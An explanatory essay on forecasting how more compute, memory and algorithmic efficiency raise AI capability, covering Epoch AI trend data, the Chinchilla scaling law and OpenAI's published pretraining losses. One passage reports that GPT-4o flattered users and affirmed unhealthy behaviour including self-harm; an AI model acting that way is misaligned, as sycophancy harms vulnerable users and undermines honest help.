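# Forecasting how extra compute and memory change AI capability thresholds and risk

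## What extra compute and memory are, and what a forecast has to connect

Forecasting AI capability from compute and memory means estimating what an AI system will be able to do from the resources used to build and run it, usually before it exists. These forecasts rely on a pattern from roughly the past fifteen years, in which systems that used more computing power have mostly been more capable. Investors and developers use the forecasts to decide what to build. People who work on safety want them because some abilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, call for stronger safeguards once they pass a certain level.

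### The vocabulary

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, programs that take in text and continue it. A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. How it continues a text depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K2.5, a model that the chip maker NVIDIA uses in its speed comparisons, has a trillion parameters.

Most of the training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a huge amount of text and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters after each error. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the developer gives the model tasks and rewards good answers, such as code that runs, so that similar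 answers become more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model, and some models do a lot of it per question because they write out long reasoning before they answer. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, with tools such as a web browser and little human help. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which measures a chip's speed.) According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 10^26 FLOP of training compute has become a standard trigger for extra government scrutiny. NVIDIA lists its Rubin chip at 3.5 × 10^16 operations per second for training in a very compact number format. At that speed, one chip would need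 about ninety years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and the 40,000 chips that NVIDIA gives for a 100-megawatt data centre would need about twenty hours. A real training run would take longer, because its chips don't run at their listed speed throughout.

Charts of compute use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. A tenfold increase covers the same distance wherever a developer starts, so the stretch from 10^25 to 10^26 operations is as long as the stretch from 10^26 to 10^27, even though the second adds ten times as many operations. When compute is plotted against time on this scale, a straight line means exponential growth.

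### Three things called memory

The word memory covers three quite different things in this field, and extra hardware directly enlarges only one of them.

Chip memory holds the numbers a processor must reach quickly to work at full speed. It is packaged right beside the processor and is mostly of a type called high-bandwidth memory. It stores the model's parameters and the key-value cache, the intermediate results that let a model continue a text without reprocessing all of it. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes. The older A100 and H100 chips had 80 in the versions that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, takes to be the best-selling. A trillion parameters at one byte each fill 1,000 gigabytes, so just holding a model of that size takes thirteen 80-gigabyte chips or four Rubins. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, also matters.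 Epoch AI notes that inference is often slowed by bandwidth rather than arithmetic.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives a maximum of a million tokens for several recent Claude models. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

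Memory can also mean the notes an agent keeps between sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents one way of doing this, in which the agent writes what it has learned to files and reads them back when it needs them. In its example, a user asks for help with a customer's support ticket. The model lists its files, finds one on customer service guidelines and one on refund policies, opens the guidelines and uses them to draft its answer. The two files total about 3.5 kilobytes and are kept on storage belonging to Anthropic's customer, away from the chip that runs the model. A file's text takes up room in the context window only once the model reads it.

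A developer with four times the chip memory can hold a larger model, hold more text for the same model, or serve more users from the same machines. The extra memory does not guarantee that the model handles long texts well, because that also depends on training. Nor does it change the notes the developer's agents keep, which the developer could greatly improve without buying more chips. These kinds of memory can also be confused with what *Parametric memory and context*, from Anthropic's teaching material, calls parametric memory, which is the facts a model can recite because training left them in its parameters. A larger training run may well add to those facts, but they are knowledge rather than storage space.

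### The chain from resources to harm

A forecast that runs from hardware to harm has to connect five quantities. The first is physical resources: chips, their memory, the electricity to run them and the time they run for. The second is effective compute, which is the amount of arithmetic those resources perform multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. A developer that learns to get the same result from half the operations has doubled its effective compute. Effective compute yields the third quantity, capability, which is what a system can do with a given set of tools and a given budget. Capability may reach the fourth, a threshold at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A system past the threshold may lead to the fifth, harm, for which the forecast needs both a probability and a severity.

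Each link depends on different evidence. Chip sales and power contracts are evidence about physical resources, controlled training experiments about algorithms, and test results about capability. A threshold is partly a human decision. Forecasting harm requires knowledge of attackers, defenders and accidents, very little of which comes from computer science. Skill at forecasting one link is therefore weak evidence of skill at the next, and uncertainty compounds along the chain. If a forecaster is 80 percent confident in each of the four links, provided the earlier ones hold, confidence in the whole chain is 0.8^4, or about 41 percent.

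A forecaster can predict compute accurately and still misjudge when a capability will arrive. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, notes that simply extending the 2020 trend in training compute would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. The report is more cautious about capabilities. It expects steady gains wherever scaling had already brought some progress, but says scaling had so far brought little progress in proving substantive new theorems unaided. It calls such proofs plausible before 2030 without giving a date, and its minimum for 2030 is an assistant that could help mathematicians formalise sketches of proofs. In November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, reported that one of its models had begun to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. A forecaster who was right about compute but took Epoch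 AI's minimum for a best guess would have predicted this ability years too late.

Epoch AI gives a reason why this link is fragile. When every existing model does no better than chance on a test, the scores can't be used to predict how much more compute models will need to beat chance. Prediction becomes much easier after the first signs of progress.

Even when everyone agrees on what a model can do, it can be hard to predict how much harm will follow. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and they released those models with additional safeguards. But an attacker also needs materials and equipment, and Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how much the need for these still holds people back. Even a forecast that correctly gave the month when models would reach expert level on laboratory questions would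 have left the number of attacks very uncertain.

### A developer with ten times the compute and four times the memory

Suppose the developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, gets ten times its current compute and four times its current chip memory. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 for the computing power of newly sold AI chips, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years.

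It is also realistic for compute to grow more than memory, at least when the chips themselves improve. TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026) relays an estimate by Raghu Sriramaneni, an engineer at the memory maker Micron, that the arithmetic speed of AI chips roughly triples every two years while their memory bandwidth less than doubles. At those rates, chips become ten times faster in a little over four years, while bandwidth grows at most 4.3 times. Micron sells memory, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. The estimate also covers bandwidth, not capacity, but capacity per chip has grown by a comparable factor, 3.6 from the 80-gigabyte chips to Rubin. A developer that bought ten times as many of the same chips would get ten times as much of both compute and memory, so the hypothetical describes a hardware upgrade more than a larger purchase of the same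 hardware.

What the developer gains depends on how it uses the extra resources. The most obvious use is a larger training run, which produces a new model with more parameters or more training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that final training runs account for a minority of compute spending, even within research and development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a laboratory's compute among capability research, serving customers and safety work, so compute used for one is unavailable to the others. A tenfold increase in total compute can therefore enlarge the training run by much more or much less than tenfold. If a developer now spends a tenth of its compute on its main run, putting half of the enlarged total into the next one makes that run fifty times as large, while using all the new compute to serve customers leaves it the same size.

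The developer can also leave the model as it is and use more computation on each task, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. Or the developer can offer longer contexts, so that the model can work with a whole archive of documents instead of a few chapters. This requires a lot of chip memory, which has grown less than compute. Finally, the developer can run more copies of the same model side by side. The copies are no more capable than before, but they can work on a thousand tasks at once instead of a hundred, provided there is enough memory to hold all the work in progress.

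These uses compete for the same machines but differ in how soon they take effect. A larger training run takes months and produces a new model, which the developer will presumably test. As soon as the new chips are running, the developer can also give a model already in service more computation per task and longer contexts, or run more copies of it. Tests of that model on the old budget may be a poor guide to what it can do on the new one.

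### Why the order of events matters

Much of this forecasting is necessary because developers cannot tell what a model will be able to do from its design. They pay for the chips and train the model for weeks or months before they find out, and they discover some of its abilities even later. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international survey of research priorities in AI safety, notes that unexpected capabilities and tendencies often come to light after a system is in use, and that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. One of its examples is the tendency of OpenAI's GPT-4o model to flatter users. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests reportedly missed how strong this tendency was, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

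Discovering a dangerous capability only after training is a problem because people can already misuse or steal the finished model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives this as the reason governments tie their rules to training compute, although rules tied to capabilities and risks would be more direct. A regulator can know how much compute a run will use before it starts, but the model's capabilities may stay unknown until after release. If the developer has published the model's parameters, it cannot take them back when somebody discovers a dangerous use.

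Even a developer that measures its progress closely may know little in advance about what its models will be able to do. In OpenAI's post of November 2026, the author expects further transformative capabilities once the company's models predict text somewhat better than they do now, but does not know what those capabilities will be or whether anyone is testing for them today. The post asks developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time they first use them.

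Preparing early can also go wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting before the evidence is in may lead to useless or even harmful measures, while waiting may leave people exposed to real dangers. The hypothetical developer faces this choice while its new chips are still on order. It could waste effort building defences against a kind of misuse that its next model turns out to be no good for. Or it could wait for the test results and find, with the model finished and customers expecting it, that the safeguards it needs will take another half a year.

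## Effective compute: how much is coming and what it is worth

By the time the hypothetical developer's new chips are running, its researchers will also have found ways to use each operation more efficiently. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures the gain as the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability has fallen since a reference date. If a capability that took 10^26 FLOP with last year's methods now takes 2.5 × 10^25, the gain is four, and a new run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

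News about the growth of AI is usually about spending, the world's stock of chips, or the size of one training run. Unlike effective compute, none of these includes better algorithms. Spending grows more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more compute every year. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give about 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds in the compute of frontier training runs. The stock of chips is shared among all owners and uses, and in September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a frontier run occupied only about 2.5 percent of it. Runs can therefore outgrow the stock for years by taking a larger share.

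Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year. Over two years it grows 225-fold, the product of a 25-fold gain in compute and a ninefold gain in efficiency. A tenfold gain takes about ten months, compared with seventeen from compute alone. The hypothetical developer's total compute grows more slowly, taking about two and a half years to increase tenfold. In that time, efficiency growing threefold a year improves almost 16-fold. If the developer's largest run grows in line with its total compute, its effective compute will be about 156 times that of the previous largest run, with efficiency contributing more to the increase than the new chips.

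### The supply of physical compute

These are Epoch AI's estimates from June to November 2026.

| What grows | Rate | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs | 5× a year | 2020 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year | 2024 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× a year (doubles every 7 months) | August 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3× a year (doubles every 10 months) | mid-2024 |
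| OpenAI's total compute | about 4× a year | end of 2023 (to end of 2025) |

The figures for data centers are probably the most reliable, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* draws on satellite images and permits. The largest is now Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis with the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. According to Epoch AI, the largest in September 2024 had the capacity of 100,000.

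The training figure is less certain because there is little public data on closed models since early 2025. Earlier in 2026, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was SpaceXAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For the newest models, fivefold growth is therefore more an extrapolation than a measurement. Part of the past growth also came from longer runs. Epoch AI estimated that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020; without that increase, fivefold growth would have been about 3.6-fold. It also estimated that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit that frontier models would reach around 2027.

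A shortage of money has not stopped the build-out so far, though financing is getting tighter. Capital spending on AI was approaching a trillion dollars a year in May 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In June, Epoch AI expected capital spending at five large technology companies to exceed their operating cash flow within months. In August, after a study of Anthropic's build-out, it still thought financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

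Power constrains single sites more than whole companies, because a developer can spread one training run over several sites. The largest sites draw about a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million US homes. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so computing capacity has grown faster than power.

Chip supply will matter more once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking compute from other customers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute. They rent most of it, so they can grow faster than the industry by outbidding other customers. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80 percent within five. From then on they can grow only as fast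 as chip production, which in turn depends on the supply of memory. Production can rise quickly. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubles within one quarter of 2026. But sustaining fourfold annual growth once the two developers reach that limit would require capital spending to more than double every year from a base of about a trillion dollars.

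### The lead-time argument and its record so far

Larger projects also take longer to build, and Epoch AI based a forecast on these lead times, using figures from mid-2025. A developer that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it almost at once. Buying up to a billion dollars' worth of chips takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion, including its power plant, takes two to three. At $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take four to five years. Across this range, each tenfold increase in spending adds roughly a year.

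Lead times slow growth because investors pay for one tenfold increase in compute at a time, waiting to see whether the resulting product earns money before funding the next, rather than committing to a thousandfold increase at once. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035 to allow for lead times. Epoch AI conceded that the added delay might be as short as four months per tenfold increase. It also expected that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of their compute.

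The slowdown has not yet reached the leading developers. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. Construction has also sped up. The forecast cited Meta's Hyperion site, then due in late 2029 or 2030, as a four-to-five-year project. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, and estimates that a gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build. Renting has worked at far more than $30 million. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, so it did not have to wait for a data center of its own to be built.

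A little over a year is a short test for a forecast that reaches to 2035, and the longest delays, those for chip factories, were always going to come last. There are also some signs of slowing. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since, though Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowing within the later period. Known plans also suggest slower growth in the largest sites. From Colossus 2 today to Hyperion in January 2028, the largest site would grow 2.5-fold in fourteen months, doubling in nearly eleven months instead of seven, unless somebody builds a larger site that is not yet public. The argument still seems right that growth will slow, but it expected the slowdown too early. The slowdown now looks more likely to come when the leading developers can no longer grow by taking chips from everyone else.

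### Measuring algorithmic progress

Nobody can observe efficiency directly, but one way to estimate it is to fix a level of capability and measure how much less compute later models need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, fell 44-fold by 2019. They pointed out that this method leaves out the progress that first makes an ability possible, which may well be the larger part.

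Another way to measure algorithmic progress is to fit a statistical model to many published systems and attribute to algorithms any improvement that growth in model size and data does not explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) used this method to estimate a gain of roughly threefold a year, a figure that many later forecasts use.

Both methods are noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that, taken literally and annualized, this would be a 5^12 gain in training efficiency, or more than 200 million-fold. Its review of the literature lists central estimates from 3× to 20× a year, some with intervals as wide as 2× to 200×. The review's best guess is 10×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×.

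The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concerns how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Developers can catch up partly through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first. Catch-up rates are therefore a good guide to how soon others can match today's capabilities, but a much worse guide to what the next frontier run will achieve.

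### Whether the multiplier is one number

Multiplying compute by a single efficiency gain assumes the gain is the same for small and large runs. Ho and colleagues checked their data for gains that change with scale and found the effect negligible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

One study tried to identify the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold total gain in compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. At this scale, all the changes together were worth less than tenfold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the full combination gave only 7.9-fold.

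They then compared, at different scales, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it began to replace in 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage is 352-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023. At that scale, Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, contributes another factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes contribute a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, and the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 percent of that on a logarithmic scale.

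The measured rate of efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. The series' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, so the rate measured against that baseline is zero.

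Scale dependence matters most to a forecaster when the growth of compute changes. While compute grows at its past pace, the threefold yearly gain in efficiency includes the bonus from scale, and a combined fifteenfold yearly gain may be about right. If compute stopped growing, the bonus would stop too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using an earlier version of the experimental figures, estimates that efficiency doubles about every 7 months along the historical path of compute and about every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. These rates equal yearly gains of 3.3-fold and 1.9-fold, and almost all of the slower gain comes from the single switch to Transformers.

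*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version as a formula. The usual model is C = A · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is C = min(A, T) · T. With A at 1,000 and T at 10, in arbitrary units, C is 100. Raising A to a million leaves C at 100, because the developer lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 takes C to 10,000, so ten times the compute gives a hundred times the capability. If anything like this holds, AI that speeds up AI research would raise capability much less without more chips. The paper also allows for another explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were scaling up, and might find other kinds if they had to work with fixed compute.

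The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the 352-fold figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The experiments tested no methods from after 2023, and a 6.5-fold gap to the older total remains.

In February 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, went further and put the gain from core algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, at probably under tenfold. The author, who disclaims expertise, first estimated three- to fivefold and raised the figure after readers objected. The post checks the estimate against nanochat, a model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tasks and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. That 600-fold saving divides roughly into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms,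 2.5 from engineering for particular machines and 8 from better data. The post also describes how a gain can easily be counted twice. If a company buys more chips, its cluster runs less efficiently as a result and its engineers repair the loss, the company may call the repair algorithmic progress, although the new chips are already in its compute figure.

Data may deserve its own term, as Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared improvements in models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with improvements in datasets over a similar period, from pages linked on Reddit to carefully filtered collections from the whole web. The improvements in data helped more, although Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models mattered little. If they are right, a developer can raise its effective compute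 by paying for better training data, perhaps without a larger run. It is unclear how well this works at the frontier, and Forethought cites a finding that filtering data helps small runs but hurts sufficiently large ones.

A constant multiplier is good enough for forecasting a year or two ahead if compute stays near its trend, but it is poor for predicting what would happen if the trend broke, for instance under a legal cap on training runs.

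### From predictable compute to predictable capability

Much AI forecasting relies on a short argument: compute drives capability, compute is predictable, so capability is predictable.

Algorithms and data also matter, which is an objection to the first premise. Epoch AI replies that the most successful algorithms are general methods for using more compute, that researchers seem to need compute to develop them, and that models increasingly use compute to generate training data. The evidence that gains grow with scale supports this reply. Still, equal growth in compute has not always brought equal growth in capability. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The estimated trend in training compute did not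 show a matching change. Reasoning training may have worked only once models were large enough, but a forecaster who looked only at compute would have missed the faster growth in capability.

As for the second premise, physical compute is fairly predictable for a year or two, because the data centres are already being built. Further out, the trend depends on longer runs, a larger share of the world's chips and patient investors, all of which have limits. A more serious problem is that the argument depends on effective compute, which also includes efficiency. Almost all the uncertainty comes from efficiency, which is harder to measure than physical compute. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for growth in training compute is four- to sixfold a year. If those rates persist for two years, compute grows 16- to 36-fold, and the top of the range is 2.25 times the bottom. The 80 percent interval for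 efficiency, 2× to 50× a year, becomes 4- to 2,500-fold over the same period, and the top is 625 times the bottom.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion requires a stable relation between compute and the capability in question. Nobody can estimate that relation for an ability that no model has shown yet, as was the case with proving new theorems in 2025, and Epoch AI does not try to predict general intelligence from compute. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that models will keep improving at roughly the recent pace on tasks where they are already improving, as long as compute and efficiency both keep growing as they have.

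### How a laboratory divides its compute

The size of the next model also depends on how a developer divides its compute, and that division can change within a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025. In 2024, R&D had the larger share, but most of that share went to experiments.

This leaves a reserve that can hide a slowdown. Suppose the final run takes 10 percent of a developer's yearly compute, and the developer will go up to 50 percent. If total compute grows fourfold a year and the run fivefold, the run's share rises by a quarter each year and reaches the limit after about seven years. If growth in total compute drops to 2.5-fold, the share has to double every year to keep the run growing fivefold, and it reaches the limit after two years and four months. Until then, anyone who tracks only the size of training runs sees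 no change. Afterwards, the runs grow only 2.5-fold a year.

Taking compute from experiments can also hold back later models. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Researchers therefore need big experiments to find the methods that raise efficiency. A developer that moves this compute into its final training run gets a larger model now, but perhaps a smaller efficiency gain for the next one.

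Serving users brings in revenue to pay for more chips, and more efficient inference lets the same chips do more work. Epoch AI found that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over one year, while its capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold. Demand can grow even faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and a developer growing that fast has to rent more chips, turn customers away or take compute from its next model.

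## Pretraining loss: the quantity that scales most predictably

The effect of compute on capability is easiest to forecast at the pretraining stage, before the model is trained to do useful work. A newly pretrained model can only continue text. Researchers measure how well it predicts text held out of its training and call the result pretraining loss, cross-entropy or log-perplexity; a lower loss means better predictions.

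Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how loss is calculated. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, and the model's loss is the average over all tokens. A token to which the model gave a probability of 90 percent has a loss of 0.11, one at 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, and one at 1 percent has a loss of 4.6. The average can be converted back into a kind of typical probability. For example, a model would have a loss of 0.91 if it gave every correct token a chance of about 40 percent.

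Loss is easier to forecast than most test scores because it reflects small improvements. If more training raises the probability of a correct token from 1 percent to 2 percent, the loss falls, even though the model would still almost never write that token. According to the 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI fitted a curve to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code.

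### From parameters and data to a law in compute

The best-known formula for loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). People usually call it the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. It is above zero because earlier text does not fully determine what comes next. For example, several words could sensibly follow "I really like". The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The 2022 constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

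To get a law in compute, a developer has to decide how to split its compute between N and D. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and with a fixed budget 1 percent more parameters means about 1 percent fewer tokens. The larger model lowers the second term by about 0.34 percent, and the lost tokens raise the third by about 0.28 percent. Enlarging the model pays until the two changes cancel, which happens when

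α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

This condition fixes the ratio between the two terms, so if the developer keeps to it while compute grows, both terms must shrink by the same factor. Suppose N grows as C^a and D as C^b. Since the product ND grows in step with C, a + b = 1, and for the terms to shrink equally, αa = βb. It follows that a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β), and the formula reduces to

L = E + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β)

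where K is a constant. The 2022 values give γ = 0.1535, or roughly 0.15.

If the hypothetical developer with ten times the compute puts all of it into one larger run, the best split is about 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the training tokens. The larger model fits easily into four times the chip memory. The loss above the floor falls to 10^−0.1535, or about 70 percent, of what it was.

At roughly the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.93, of which 0.24 is above the floor. A tenfold increase in compute removes 30 percent of that 0.24 but lowers the total by less than 4 percent, to 1.86. Each further tenfold increase removes 30 percent of what is left, so halving the gap to the floor takes about ninety times the compute. If the developer also gets the efficiency gains worked out earlier, its effective compute rises to 156 times the old level, which removes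 a little over half the gap.

Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in 2024 and got values for these constants that imply an exponent near 0.18. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes 34 percent of the gap instead of 30 percent. The constants are also specific to one dataset and one tokenizer, so developers today have to fit their own, and the leading ones don't publish theirs.

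### What OpenAI published

In November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a held-out part of its own codebase. At the same time, it proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on this measure. The table adds the typical probability for each loss.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model | Ability OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
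| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive use of written step-by-step reasoning, which led to today's reasoning models |
| below 0.8 | over 45% | Recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | A model whose name the post does not give | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
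| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Still ahead | Further transformative abilities, of a kind OpenAI cannot name |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between a chatbot that could hold a conversation and a model that solves problems mathematicians had failed to solve. Many tokens in any program are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or a variable name that has just appeared, so the improvement probably comes mostly from the minority that take some understanding.

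Microsoft's MAI-2 Base can be compared on the same scale because Microsoft used OpenAI's test set, with permission, and cuts text into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, reported a loss of 0.819 for the model and said this was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka would have liked to see training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead, and without it the chart can't be used to test the scaling law relating loss to compute. The chart shows that loss kept falling, but any given fall could have come from a larger run, better algorithms or better data.

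### Why the floor matters so much

OpenAI does not know the floor for its own test set. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would take a perfect predictor, and a floor estimated by fitting a curve depends heavily on the curve. This makes it very hard to work back from a fall in loss to the compute behind it. The law in compute gives the required increase as

((0.91 − E)/(0.76 − E))^(1/γ)

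for the fall from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. The following figures are only an illustration. They use the 2022 exponent, which comes from ordinary text and may be wrong for code, and three floors chosen to show the effect. The last two columns imagine that the hypothetical developer's current model is at 0.76.

| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed for 0.91 → 0.76 | Loss after ten times more | Further increase needed to reach 0.70 |
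|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 20× | 0.68 | about 5.5× |
| 0.6 | about 75× | 0.71 | about 21× |
| 0.7 | about 3,500× | 0.74 | no amount is enough |

With a floor of 0.5, ten times the compute takes the developer all the way through the window in which OpenAI expects new abilities, but with a floor of 0.7 the developer never reaches that window. The published losses fit all three rows, so anyone who extends the curve by eye is in effect guessing the floor.

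In the middle column, a fall from 0.76 to 0.74 removes as large a share of the remaining gap to the 0.7 floor as the fall to 0.68 does in the first row, even though it looks like a slowdown. OpenAI similarly warns that progress will appear to slow near the floor, while each small gain will correspond to a larger leap in intelligence.

If models can reach 0.68, as OpenAI expects, the floor is below that, which narrows the range a little. With this exponent, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would then have taken less than about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. But at the combined growth rate used earlier, fifteenfold a year, effective compute grows about 3,400-fold in three years, and GPT-4 is more than three years old. Perhaps the exponent is smaller for code (0.13 would be enough to reconcile the two figures), or perhaps OpenAI's base models fell behind the trend for part of that time.

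### The acceleration of 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted the losses against release dates in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend. The date of the bend and both slopes were fitted together so that the lines pass as close as possible to the points. The bend came out in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before it and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. METR left out an unreleased internal model that also appears on OpenAI's chart.

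Thirteen models are not many for estimating two slopes and a bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. A forecast starting from 0.76 reaches the 0.68 to 0.70 window in five or six months at the recent rate, but takes about three years at the old rate.

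The scaling law suggests that the slow fall in loss before 2026 needs at least as much explaining as the fast fall since. If effective compute grows fifteenfold in a year, the loss above the floor shrinks by 34 percent. For a model with a loss of 0.91, that is a fall of between 0.07 and 0.14 in the first year, using the same three floors as before. From 2022 to 2025, loss fell at a third of the lower rate. Since then it has fallen slightly faster than the higher rate, although the law predicts that the yearly fall gets smaller as loss approaches the floor.

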